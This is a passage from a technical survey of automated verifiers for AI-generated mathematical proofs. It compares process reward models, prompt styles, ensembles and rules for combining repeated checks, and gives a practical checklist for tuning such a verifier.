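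The team also trained PRMs that output only a number, using the same base models and all 712,000 step labels in their copy of PRM800K, about 90 times as many as ThinkPRM used. ThinkPRM scored up to 8 points higher than these PRMs on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench. These scores measure only whether a model correctly judged the whole solution as right or wrong, so they are not comparable with the ProcessBench scores for GenPRM and R-PRM.

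Part of ThinkPRM's gain over the untrained models came from reaching a usable verdict more often. Training raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score on the OlympiadBench part from 72.8 to 87.3 and cut its share of unusable outputs from 13.3% to 2.3%. The smallest model's score rose from 5.0 to 76.3, but more than half of its outputs had no usable verdict before training.

ThinkPRM also did better outside mathematics, although it was trained only on mathematical checks. The team used each verifier to choose among sampled answers. ThinkPRM's choices were 8% more accurate than the number-only PRM's on physics questions and 4.5% more accurate on programming problems. There were only 86 physics questions, so 8% is about seven of them. Training on 65,000 checks instead of 1,000 improved results in mathematics but made them somewhat worse in other subjects.

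ThinkPRM drew on more than its 8,000 labels, because its base models had already learned to reason at length. A PRM that outputs only a number can't write that reasoning out. Still, the result is useful to a developer who can afford a few thousand expert labels but not several hundred thousand.

The checks have to be filtered by whether their verdicts on individual steps match the step labels. When the team ignored those labels and kept checks whose overall verdict matched the final answer's correctness, the resulting verifier was clearly worse, even though it was trained on 128,000 checks, compared with 65,000 under the step filter.

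The step labels can come from rollouts instead of people. With rollout labels from Math-Shepherd, the 1.5-billion-parameter ThinkPRM scored 75.8 and 76.5 on the two parts of ProcessBench, compared with 76.3 and 75.7 with human labels. This is surprising, since rollout labels alone produced weak error detectors on hard problems. A likely reason is that the filter keeps a check only if the model's own reasoning agrees with every rollout label, which removes many of the bad labels. The test may also miss the remaining problems, because a verifier that places the error one step too early still gets full credit for rejecting the solution.

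Khalifa and colleagues also report a weakness that matters for repair. Once ThinkPRM has marked a step wrong, it becomes more likely to mark later steps wrong even if they are right. In the extended Solution A, it might therefore mark the correct step A6 wrong.

### GenPRM: answer keys, code and repeated checks

GenPRM gets its labels from answer keys instead of human annotators. Zhao and colleagues started with the 7,500 training problems in MATH and ran between 32 and 128 rollouts per step, with more for problems that the model seldom solved. They then adjusted the labels by looking at relative progress:

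relative progress = success rate after the step / success rate before it

A step counts as correct if this ratio is at least 0.8. If a step cuts the success rate from 0.50 to 0.25, the ratio is 0.5 and the step counts as wrong, though it would be correct under a hard label because a quarter of the rollouts still succeed. The adjustment raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 73.2 to 75.2. A stricter threshold of 1 lowered it to 72.3, probably because sound steps often leave the success rate unchanged and sampling noise can push the ratio just below 1.

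The reasoning model QwQ-32B then wrote an analysis and a Python program for each step, ran the program, and continued with the program's output in its context. Keeping only the examples in which QwQ-32B's verdicts agreed with the adjusted labels left 23,000 for training.

A drawback of this filter is that it can remove solutions like B from the training set. With the invented counts, B2's ratio is 1/0.75, or 1.33, so its label is "correct". If QwQ-32B rejects B2, the two labels disagree and the filter removes the solution. GenPRM would therefore be trained on few examples of a right answer with a rejected step.

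GenPRM also runs code when it checks new solutions. In one example, a solution replaced cos 86° with sin 2°, and GenPRM approved the step in its written analysis. The code's output then showed that the two values differ. After some confused attempts to explain the difference, GenPRM found that cos 86° equals sin 4° and rejected the step.

The written analysis contributed more to GenPRM's score than the code did. With eight checks per step, a version trained only to write analyses scored 78.8, one trained only to write and run code scored 69.6, and one trained to do both scored 80.5.

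Averaging eight checks helped at every size:

| GenPRM size | One check | Eight checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 57.3 | 63.4 |
| 7 billion | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| 32 billion | 77.6 | 82.6 |

With eight checks, the 7-billion-parameter model beat a 72-billion-parameter PRM that outputs only a number, which scored 78.3. But QwQ-32B, which wrote the training analyses, scored 83.7 with no special training as a verifier. The method therefore gave the smaller model most of QwQ-32B's checking ability.

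ThinkPRM and GenPRM both depend on outside labels to decide which written checks to train on. ThinkPRM needs human step labels or rollout labels, and GenPRM uses rollout labels. Rollout labels require an answer key, so neither method applies directly to proof problems that have no final answer and no expert labels.

### How much the wording matters

Just asking a verifier for a different output format can change its results considerably. Khalifa and colleagues tried three formats on models that had not been trained as verifiers. The scores again measure the verdict on the whole solution.

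| What the model had to give | QwQ-32B-Preview, OlympiadBench / Omni-MATH | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, OlympiadBench / Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|
| A critique, then one yes or no | 50.6 / 55.5 | 72.8 / 67.8 |
| The first wrong step, then yes or no | 65.4 / 69.0 | 77.7 / 76.6 |
| A verdict on every step | 40.1 / 36.6 | 73.3 / 71.4 |

Having to name the first wrong step helped both models, perhaps because it forces them to commit to a specific fault, but it produced unusable outputs in 17% to 18% of cases.

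In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania studied prompts for checking whole proofs in more depth. They compared two of the strongest models then available, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with four smaller open models (GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5 with 35 and 122 billion).

The verifiers judged proofs of olympiad-level problems from three datasets, IMO-GradingBench, ProofArena and ProofBench. Language models had written the proofs, and human experts had graded them. Where the grades ran from 0 to 7, only a 7 counted as correct. The verifiers saw neither the grading rubric nor a reference solution.

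The team tested each model with three prompts. One gave minimal grading instructions, one required a strict step-by-step review, and one provided a general scoring scale. The team measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of correct work accepted and the percentage of incorrect work rejected, so a verifier that accepts everything scores 50%.

Averaged over prompts and datasets, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for the smaller Qwen3.5 to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models were much less consistent. When the team ran the same prompt three times on each proof, the share of proofs that got three identical verdicts was up to 25 percentage points lower than with the two frontier models. More reasoning effort made all the models more consistent.

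Papers use "false negative" differently, which matters when comparing these results with others. Naik and colleagues call it a false negative when a verifier accepts a flawed proof, because they treat finding an error as the positive result, and *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) does the same. Most papers, including *QED*, treat "correct" as the positive result, so they call accepting a flawed proof a false positive. In the terms used here, the smaller models' catch rate was 13.3 points lower on average than the frontier models', while their pass rate on correct work differed by only 1.1 points.

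The strict prompt, known as GIMO, lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points. It made the models more likely to reject correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suggest that a line-by-line review can miss the overall structure of a proof, which may resolve an apparent problem in a single line.

A strict prompt can also help when a model is too lenient. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) tried GIMO on Qwen3-30B, an open model that was far too lenient. Under a general prompt, the model accepted 99.9% of the correct proofs, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. Under GIMO, it accepted 87% of the correct proofs, and 58% of the proofs it accepted were correct. Because strictness hurts a model that already rejects most flawed proofs, a prompt that works for one verifier needs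 testing again on the next.

Strict checks can also fail on valid proofs that rely on conventions specialists leave unstated. The verifier in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* approved eight of 11 valid proofs and got stuck on or rejected the other three. One of these three proofs divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The stated definition allowed those entries to be zero, but the human expert had assumed they were not. A strict prompt should therefore list such conventions.

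### Repeating the flaw or silently repairing it

Naik and colleagues read the checks in which a model had accepted a flawed proof and found two recurring failures, which occurred in all the models.

In some checks, the verifier repeats the flawed argument and approves it. In the paper's example, a proof combines inequalities in an invalid way, and GPT-OSS-120B restated the combination without examining it. The failed check of A4 above contains the same kind of mistake.

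In other cases, the verifier repairs the proof without reporting the flaw. When one proof left out part of a case analysis, GPT-OSS-120B filled the gap with its own argument and accepted the proof. On B2, such a check might derive that the product equals x² + 4/x² + 5, which is smallest at √2, and mark B2 correct. This mathematics is right, but none of it appears in Solution B.

These failures call for different instructions. A prompt can counter repetition by having the model list each claim's premises and check whether the claim follows from them. The team's "Proof Repair" prompt counters silent repair by using the model's tendency to fix things. It has the model ask of each step, "If this step were wrong, what would need to change to fix it?" If the model can name a specific change that the proof needs, its verdict must be "incorrect". For example, a model that supplies the missing algebra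 for B2 must reject B2.

Proof Repair came from an automated search. The team had GPT-5 Mini describe the error in each of 140 flawed proofs from IMO-GradingBench, using reference solutions and grading rubrics. Claude Code, a programming agent, then revised a set of prompts until GPT-OSS-120B could find nearly all the errors with at least one of them. With the final set of 12 prompts, GPT-OSS-120B found all but three. An error counted as found only if another model call judged that it matched GPT-5 Mini's description.

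No single prompt came close. The strictest, whose default verdict is "incorrect", found 108 of the 140. The result shows that a smaller model can often find an error under the right instructions, but it doesn't provide a usable verifier. The search used these same 140 proofs, the team inspected only 15 of GPT-5 Mini's descriptions, and some of the prompts wrongly rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. The prompts also worked less well with Qwen3.5-35B, which found only 90 of the errors.

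### Twelve checks and eight approvals

To get a usable verifier, Naik and colleagues ran a second search that rewarded accepting correct proofs as well as rejecting flawed ones. It produced an ensemble of 12 calls to the same model. Five calls use the same general grading prompt. The other seven each use a prompt for a different check, such as finding the first unjustified step, comparing what the proof shows with what the problem requires, or checking the conditions of every theorem. The ensemble accepts a proof if at least eight calls approve it.

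The ensemble raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on ProofBench from 75.5% to 85.2% and its consistency across repeated runs from 76.8% to 92.0%. This is a reasonably fair test because the search used a different judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, and tuning proofs from a different benchmark, IMO-GradingBench.

The variety of prompts mattered. Merging all 12 into one long prompt worked about as well as an ordinary prompt. Running the best single prompt 12 times also did worse than the ensemble, even with the voting threshold that worked best.

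The team concludes that frontier models are not essential for checking proofs. That conclusion is weaker when the main goal is to reject flawed proofs. On IMO-GradingBench, GPT-OSS-120B with the ensemble accepted 14% of flawed proofs, compared with 5% for a single call to GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort. But the ensemble matched Gemini 3.1 Pro with low reasoning effort and rejected fewer correct proofs than any other verifier in that comparison.

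The ensemble's prompts, which do not include Proof Repair, also set different standards of rigour. One prompt has the model reject a proof only for "a specific, unfixable flaw". B2's gap takes one line to fix, so that call should accept Solution B. The general grading prompt treats any unjustified leap as a reason to reject. If all five calls using this prompt notice the gap, those five votes are enough to reject B, but if one of them misses it and the other seven calls approve, B passes with eight votes.

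A developer with a narrower task can tune a single prompt instead. For *TCS-BENCH*, experts reviewed machine-written proofs of problems outside the benchmark until they had 50 correct and 50 incorrect ones. An automatic search then revised the verifier's prompt until the verifier was more than 90% accurate. That figure seems to come from the same 100 proofs that guided the search, so accuracy on new proofs is probably lower. Setting aside some of the labelled proofs for a final test would show how much lower.

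## Longer checks, repeated checks and how to combine them

Naik and colleagues' rule of eight approvals out of 12 is only one way to combine checks. A developer with a working verifier and some computation to spare can:

- let a single check reason for longer,
- run several checks and follow the majority,
- run several checks and reject the work if any of them objects,
- divide the work into smaller pieces and check each piece, or
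- generate more candidate solutions and check each one less.

Published results on these options seem to contradict each other. Much of the disagreement comes from the rule for combining the verdicts.

### If the checks were independent

Suppose that one check accepts 94% of correct proofs and rejects 49% of flawed ones. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports these rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro on machine-written proofs of university-level problems. Suppose also that repeated checks are independent, so that a flawed proof that passes one check is no more likely than any other flawed proof to pass the next.

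If a pipeline runs k checks and rejects a proof on any objection, then:

- catch rate = 1 − (1 − 0.49)^k
- pass rate on correct work = 0.94^k

A majority vote of nine checks rejects a proof only if at least five of them object. The binomial distribution gives the rejection rate for this rule and for rules that require a different number of objections.

| Rule | Catch rate | Pass rate on correct work | Balanced F1 |
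|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 49.0% | 94.0% | 64.4% |
| Majority of nine | 47.5% | over 99.9% | 64.4% |
| Any objection in three | 86.7% | 83.1% | 84.9% |
| Any objection in eight | 99.5% | 61.0% | 75.6% |
| Two or more objections in eight | 96.0% | 92.1% | 94.0% |

Majority voting makes the more likely verdict even more likely. A single check here catches 49% of flaws, so a majority vote of nine checks catches slightly fewer than one check does. If a single check caught 60%, a majority of nine would catch 73%.

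Rejecting a proof if any of eight checks reports an error catches nearly every flawed proof but also rejects 39% of the correct ones. That may be acceptable for a training set, where discarding a correct proof wastes only the computation that produced it. If half the proofs are correct, 35% of those that a single check accepts are flawed, compared with less than 1% of those that pass all eight. The rule would be a poor way to grade a benchmark, because it would reject many correct proofs.

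### When checks share a blind spot

Repeated checks by one model are not independent. If every check misses a given flaw, repetition doesn't help. In the extreme case, every check catches the flaw in the same 49% of flawed proofs and misses it in the rest, so the catch rate is 49% under every rule in the table.

In a less extreme, more realistic case, 30% of flawed proofs get past every check, and each check has a 70% chance of catching each of the others. A single check still catches 49% of flawed proofs. Rejecting a proof if any of eight checks objects now catches 70% of flawed proofs instead of 99.5%, while rejecting it if a majority of nine object catches 63% instead of 47.5%. A developer therefore can't predict from the single-check catch rate alone how much repetition will help.

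Dependence between passes also reduces the number of correct proofs rejected, because the false alarms tend to fall on the same proofs. Kong and colleagues' own verifier accepts a proof only if all eight passes approve it. This rule raised its catch rate from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered its pass rate from 81.4% to 79.4%. If the passes had been independent, the pass rate would have fallen to 19%.

Using several different models does not necessarily remove shared blind spots. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed the verdicts of eight language-model judges on solutions by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

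Iyengar gives each solution its own probability q that a randomly chosen judge accepts it. As the number of votes grows, a majority accepts every solution with q above one half and rejects every solution with q below it. Wrong answers that fool most judges become more certain to pass. Whether this does harm depends on how much voting also helps correct answers. Voting lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct if

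(wrong answers accepted by vote / wrong answers accepted by one judge) > (correct answers accepted by vote / correct answers accepted by one judge)

On MATH-500, replacing one judge call with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. The rate for wrong answers rose proportionally more, so voting did slight harm by this measure. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, voting cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct answers by 7%. It also raised the share of GPQA questions for which the system submitted a correct answer, by 1.2 percentage points with four candidate solutions per question and by 4.8 points with 64. On MATH-500, that share changed by at most 0.3 points.

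A fixed check can also become less reliable when a stronger model writes the solutions. Iyengar compared programs by 17 models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, treating the original tests as the verifier and the results of a larger set of tests as the correct answer. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Ranking the 17 models by skill gave almost the same order as ranking them by the share of their wrong programs that passed.

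Reward models showed a similar pattern, but it was easier to fix because they output a score with an adjustable passing threshold, which pass/fail tests don't have. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed more of the wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine of the 19 passed more of the larger model's wrong answers, about what chance would give.

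### Hard2Verify: weak verifiers accept nearly everything

Pandit and colleagues released Hard2Verify in October 2025 to test verifiers on difficult work by the strongest models of that time. They took 80 problems from ten recent contests, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and 200 remained after the team removed those with overlong steps or broken output. Of these solutions, 78.5% are for open-ended problems, where a verifier can't succeed by relying on a memorized answer.

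Experts labelled all 1,860 steps and marked 1,080 correct and 780 wrong. Only 42 of the 200 solutions were correct throughout. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 72 of the 200, but only four of its solutions were correct throughout. Errors tended to appear after a few correct steps. After the first labelling, each solution went through three rounds of review. The labellers had the official solutions and could also use language models as aids, so the labels may miss some of the same errors as the models under test.

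The team tested 29 verifiers, of which 23 were generative and six were PRMs that output only a number. These are some of the results for individual steps:

| Verifier | Pass rate on correct steps | Catch rate | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 83.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 74.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 60.4% |
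| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 98.4% | 10.1% | 18.4% |

The weakest generative verifiers accepted more correct steps than GPT-5 did, but only because they accepted almost every step. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's solution stated a general claim but proved it for only one input. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

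Scores on easier benchmarks did not predict these failures. Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 at locating the first error on ProcessBench but 2.5 on Hard2Verify, and the 72-billion-parameter PRM fell from 78.3 to 37.3. Pandit and colleagues observe that the generative verifiers rank roughly in order of their ability to solve hard problems, and suggest that verification may require some solving ability.

GPT-5 rejected a solution if it judged any step wrong. It caught only 78.7% of the flawed steps but rejected 93.7% of the flawed solutions, because a flawed solution often contains several wrong steps. However, it accepted only 85.7% of the correct solutions, because a single false alarm was enough to reject one.

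#### Two prompts for finding the first error

Pandit and colleagues compared two ways of locating the first error. They either asked for its position directly or asked for a verdict on every step and took the first "no". The balanced F1 scores were:

| Verifier | Asked for the first error | Asked for a verdict on every step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 62.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 45.3 | 57.8 |
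| Seed-OSS-36B | 45.2 | 33.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.3 | 11.9 |

A model asked to judge every step may inspect each one more closely, but this helps only if it can judge them well. This would fit Khalifa and colleagues' finding that two weaker models did better when asked for the first wrong step. Because the results vary so much, Pandit and colleagues advise testing both prompts on each verifier.

#### Models checking their own solutions

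GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both more likely to accept correct steps in their own solutions than in the other models' solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps and 85.1% of GPT-5's. It also caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in the other models'.

GPT-5 also had its lowest catch rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions, so Gemini's low catch rate on its own work may be due to harder-to-find errors rather than leniency. All three models caught Claude Sonnet 4's errors most often. A verifier will therefore probably look better when tested on a weak model's solutions than on a strong model's.

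Pandit and colleagues also report that, on most problems, a model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. They take this as a hopeful sign that verification is easier than solving. This is weak evidence, though, because a verifier that accepts every step would make the two shares equal. If a model wrote 70% of its steps correctly, accepting all of them would give the right verdict on 70%.

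### Longer reasoning compared with voting

The same team tested two ways of spending more computation on each check. One was to lengthen the reasoning by switching models from their low to their high reasoning setting. Balanced F1 on steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6 for gpt-oss-120B and from 59.7 to 70.9 for gpt-oss-20B. GPT-5 improved by about 12% in relative terms.

One experiment tested repetition by sampling 32 short checks of each solution from gpt-oss-20B at its low reasoning setting. Majority votes on each step, taken over groups of four to 16 of those checks, were barely better than a single short check and much worse than one check at the high setting.

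Pandit and colleagues suggest that step checking is inherently sequential, so one careful reading works better than many hurried ones. Another possible explanation is that the verifier caught too few errors for voting to help. At its high setting, gpt-oss-20B accepted 93% of correct steps. If it accepted about as many at its low setting, a balanced F1 of 59.7 implies that it caught only about 44% of errors. A majority vote would then be expected to help little, because it misses an error whenever most of the 16 checks miss it, even if some find it.

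### Rejecting on any objection

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, studied the rule that one objection is enough. They compared three versions:

- Simple: run the same check of the whole proof n times.
- Vertical: split the proof into chunks of a few lines and run one check on each. The model sees the whole proof but has to judge only its chunk.
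- Progressive: check the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stop after any round in which a check finds an error.

With three rounds and a minimum chunk of six lines, progressive checking of a 24-line proof takes at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks. A proof with an obvious error may need only one check. The model is prompted to accept work with small, easily fixed slips, which limits how many correct proofs are rejected because of a single objection.

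The main tests used 300 proofs from IMO-GradingBench. The team measured cost in output tokens, with input tokens converted at their relative price.

| Verifier and method | Balanced F1 | Tokens per proof | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, one check | 0.78 | 2,976 | $0.0060 |
| GPT-5-mini, simple, 12 checks | 0.87 | 35,676 | $0.0714 |
| GPT-5-mini, progressive, up to 7 checks | 0.85 | 7,147 | $0.0143 |
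| Qwen3-30B, one check | 0.52 | 3,089 | $0.0013 |
| Qwen3-30B, simple, 12 checks | 0.77 | 40,667 | $0.0175 |
| Qwen3-30B, progressive, up to 7 checks | 0.79 | 11,680 | $0.0049 |

For GPT-5-mini, progressive checking gave most of the improvement of 12 full checks with a fifth of the compute. It raised the share of flawed proofs caught from about 68% to 84%, but lowered the share of correct proofs accepted from 92% to 86%. Majority voting barely changed the score, regardless of the number of checks.

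Some of the correct proofs that progressive checking appears to reject are mislabelled in the benchmark. The team reviewed a sample of rejected proofs that had the human label "correct". GPT-5 had found a critical error in nine of 20 cases, a minor one in nine, and nothing valid in two. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had found a critical error in eight of ten. Qwen3-30B's objections were baseless in 18 of 20. The samples are small, but the contrast matters for anyone tuning a strict rule, because the same fall in the measured pass rate can reflect better or worse checking, depending on the model.

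Huang and colleagues also used the checks to guide a solver. Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote solutions to the six problems of the 2025 IMO and revised them after each rejection, and the team graded the final versions by hand. The model scored 13 of 42 points without checks, 17 with 12 simple checks per round and 22 with progressive checks. It used 129,000 tokens without checks, 1.31 million with simple checks and about 985,000 with progressive ones. The team ran each method only once, and the score on one problem fell from six to four when they added checks, so the exact differences are not reliable.

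### Why the results on repetition disagree

Huang and colleagues found that repeating GPT-5-mini's check improved its scores with less compute than raising its reasoning effort did. Pandit and colleagues found that longer reasoning helped a lot but repeating the check hardly helped. The results most likely differ because Huang's team treated any single objection as a rejection, while Pandit's team took a majority vote.

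A later experiment supports this. It repeated checks on Hard2Verify, with Pandit and colleagues' prompt as its baseline. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* reports eight runs by GPT-5.4 mini, in which a step counted as wrong if any run marked it wrong. Together, the runs caught around 90% of the flawed steps, but the number of false alarms also rose with each run. Repetition can therefore find errors on this benchmark if the runs that miss an error can't outvote those that find it. The experiment used a newer model than gpt-oss-20B, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

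Averaging or voting does work in other studies. Averaging eight checks improved GenPRM's results, and voting on individual steps improved SPARK, a method of producing training data. GenPRM found most errors with a single check, and when most checks find an error, voting corrects for the occasional one that misses it. Naik and colleagues' ensemble is a compromise between the two rules, since five objections out of 12 are enough to reject.

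### Dividing the proof into self-contained pieces

Repeating a check stops helping when every run misses the same errors, which seems to happen with research-level proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization* tests a different kind of check for these proofs. A language model first rewrites the proof as modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. A verifier then judges each module separately, assuming that the results the module cites are correct. A final model call decides which reported faults are serious enough to count and locates them in the original proof.

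In one olympiad solution, an early result showed only that a set could not contain both d and −d. A later lemma used this result as if it showed that all nonzero elements of the set had the same sign. The verifier caught the error when the earlier result appeared next to the lemma's argument. A check of Solution A's last step, "the minimum is 8", could work the same way. The premise would be that the product is at least 8, and the module would have to prove that the product equals 8 for some x.

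After eight runs on Hard2Verify, modular checking caught about as many flawed steps as the plain check and raised 28% fewer false alarms per proof. The difference in errors caught was larger on research papers. One test used GPT-5.5 to check 16 machine-written proofs of research problems, in which expert referees had identified 24 errors. A single plain check found 54% of the errors, and repeating it added almost nothing. Modular checking found 66% in one run and 71% after repeated runs. With both methods, about three-quarters of the faults reported by a single run were real.

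Neither method is close to sufficient for research mathematics. In a larger test on 100 published papers with errors that their authors later corrected, both missed roughly 40% of the known errors even after eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini. The rewriting can also silently repair or change the proof, so the pipeline can optionally compare the modules with the original text.

### More solutions or more checks

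A pipeline that needs one good solution can also generate more candidates. This works only as far as the verifier can tell them apart. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability s per attempt, and the pipeline submits a random candidate from those that the verifier accepts. Iyengar shows that, however many candidates the model writes, the chance of submitting a correct one cannot exceed

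s × pass rate / (s × pass rate + (1 − s) × (1 − catch rate))

With s = 0.3 and the single check from the start of this section, the limit is 44%. Using eight independent checks and rejecting any candidate that fails one of them would raise the limit to 98%, and the pipeline would accept about one candidate in five. But if 30% of flawed solutions pass every check, the limit is only 47%, because this rule still rejects many correct solutions.

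When only the final answer matters, there is a cheaper alternative, which is to sample many solutions and take the most common answer. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared this with generative verification at equal cost. If a check is λ times as long as a solution, the cost of S solutions with V checks each, measured in solutions, is

cost = S × (1 + λV)

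In the main experiment λ was 2, so writing 16 solutions and checking each one 32 times took as much compute as writing 16 × 65 = 1,040 solutions.

The solver was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the verifier was the same model after training on checks written by GPT-4o. With scores averaged over 32 checks, the verifier matched the accuracy of answer voting and needed only a quarter as many solutions. But when the team included the computation used for the checks, the verifier needed eight times as much computation to match voting on MATH, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. Results were similar for a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, on competition problems from 2025, where verification needed four times as much computation to match voting and 16 times as much for a 2.5% gain.

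Checking was more useful on hard problems. On the 2024 AIME, it almost doubled the small Llama model's success rate, but took 256 times as much computation. When the most common answer is wrong, writing more solutions doesn't improve answer voting, but a good verifier can still pick out a rare correct solution.

Singhi and colleagues also estimated how best to divide a growing compute budget between solutions and checks on MATH. The best number of solutions grew as the budget to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per solution grew as the budget to the power 0.39. A budget ten times larger would therefore be best spent on about 3.7 times as many solutions, with about 2.5 times as many checks of each.

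Iyengar's results suggest that no such rule works everywhere. An adaptation of these exponents came within 0.05 percentage points of the best possible setting on MATH-500 but lost 1.2 points on GPQA. Using one judge call per solution was nearly ideal on MATH-500 but lost 2.6 points on GPQA. Always using nine calls lost 1.7 points on MATH-500 and 3.8 on GPQA.

Iyengar's alternative is a planner that estimates success rates and the judges' errors from a labelled pilot, typically with 32 solutions per problem. The best version for each benchmark came within 0.04 points of the ideal on MATH-500 and 0.02 on GPQA. The planner had to account for how the judges' accuracy varied from problem to problem. When it used one average rate for all problems, it predicted a gain of 10.0 points from nine judge calls on GPQA with 64 solutions, but the real gain was 4.8.

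Checking can lower the success rate when there is only one candidate. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software faults, an agent's first attempt fixed 32.5% of the faults. Accepting only attempts that a verifier scored above 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some working fixes and there was no other attempt to use instead.

Singhi and colleagues' preference for generating more solutions does not carry over directly to Huang and colleagues' olympiad problems, because proofs have no short final answer to vote on and a checker has to read them. Voting on answers would also accept a solution like B.

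### Choosing a setting

A developer can choose among these options with a modest set of expert labels. The counts in the fourth step are invented.

1. Decide which mistake costs more. For training data or a proof that others will rely on, a flawed solution that gets through is usually worse than a correct one thrown away. For grading, both matter. If only a short final answer matters, begin with answer voting and add checks when more solutions stop helping.

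2. Collect about 50 correct and 50 flawed solutions from the model that the pipeline will actually check, and set aside a similar number for a final test. With 50 flawed solutions, a measured catch rate of 80% has a standard error of nearly six points, so small differences between settings mean little.

3. Run one check per solution at each available reasoning effort and with two or three prompts. If higher effort clearly raises the catch rate, use it before adding repeated checks.

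4. Run the best check eight times on every solution and count the objections. A single set of runs is enough to compare all the combination rules:

| Objections out of eight | Flawed solutions | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 40 |
| One | 10 | 5 |
| Two to four | 8 | 3 |
| Five or more | 20 | 2 |

Rejecting a solution on any objection would catch 38 of the 50 flawed solutions (76%) and pass 40 of the correct ones (80%). Requiring two objections would catch 56% and pass 90%, and requiring five would catch 40% and pass 96%. Here requiring one objection gives the best balance, although requiring two did better in the independent case.

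5. Look at the 12 flawed solutions with no objections. More runs of the same check will probably miss most of them. Try smaller pieces, a different prompt or another model on these solutions, and compare the options at equal cost. Run any new check on the correct solutions too.

6. Have an expert read the objections to correct solutions before loosening the rule. Some of them may have found real errors that the labels missed.

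7. Measure the chosen setting once on the solutions set aside at the start, and repeat the measurement whenever a new model writes the solutions.

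## Checking steps with code, sources and formal proof

The verdicts are still a language model's judgments, however well a developer tunes the rule that combines them. For part of the check, a pipeline can instead run a program to compute a value, consult a document for a fact, or use a proof checker that accepts only valid inferences. A model usually still decides what to compute, look up or translate for the proof checker, and it can make errors in doing so.

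### Running code

Solution A claimed that the minimum of (x + 1/x)(x + 4/x) over positive x is 8. Two lines of Python test this:

```python
f = lambda x: (x + 1/x) * (x + 4/x)
print(min((f(k/100), k/100) for k in range(1, 1001)))
```

The smallest of the 1,000 values is about 9.00007, at x = 1.41. This is strong evidence against A4 but not a proof, because a function can dip between two grid points. A computer algebra system can settle the matter by confirming that, for every x except 0,

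(x + 1/x)(x + 4/x) = 9 + (x − 2/x)²

A square is never negative, so the product never falls below 9.

A numerical test can prove some claims but only refute others. One counterexample refutes "the product is at least 10 for every x", but no number of successful trials proves it. One example proves "some x makes the product 9", but failed attempts to find one don't refute it.

Code also tests whether a step is true, not whether the solution has justified it. The program above supports B2, which says the product is smallest at √2, even though Solution B gives no valid reason for this claim. The programs that GenPRM writes for each step have the same limitation unless they test the inference itself.

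### Looking for evidence in documents

Many questions outside mathematics combine several factual requirements, and a wrong answer can meet most of them. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FINEVERIFY*, check each requirement separately:

1. A model splits the question into sub-questions, one per requirement.
2. For each candidate answer, the model retrieves documents and marks every sub-question "supported", "not found" or "contradicted".
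3. The candidate's score is the share of sub-questions marked "supported". A perfect score ends the search. Otherwise the system returns the highest-scoring candidate once it has used up its attempts.

FineVerify, using four attempts per question on four sets of search questions, raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 59.2% for a single attempt to 67.4%, and Gemini-3-flash's from 71.3% to 76.9%. Asking the model to combine the four answers did nearly as well (66.3% and 76.8%), though it cost more with GPT-5-mini. FineVerify's advantage grew with more attempts. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard browsing questions, GPT-5-mini reached 70.0% with 16 attempts, up from 49.5% with one. Majority voting hardly improved with more attempts, because correct answers were rare among many plausible wrong ones.

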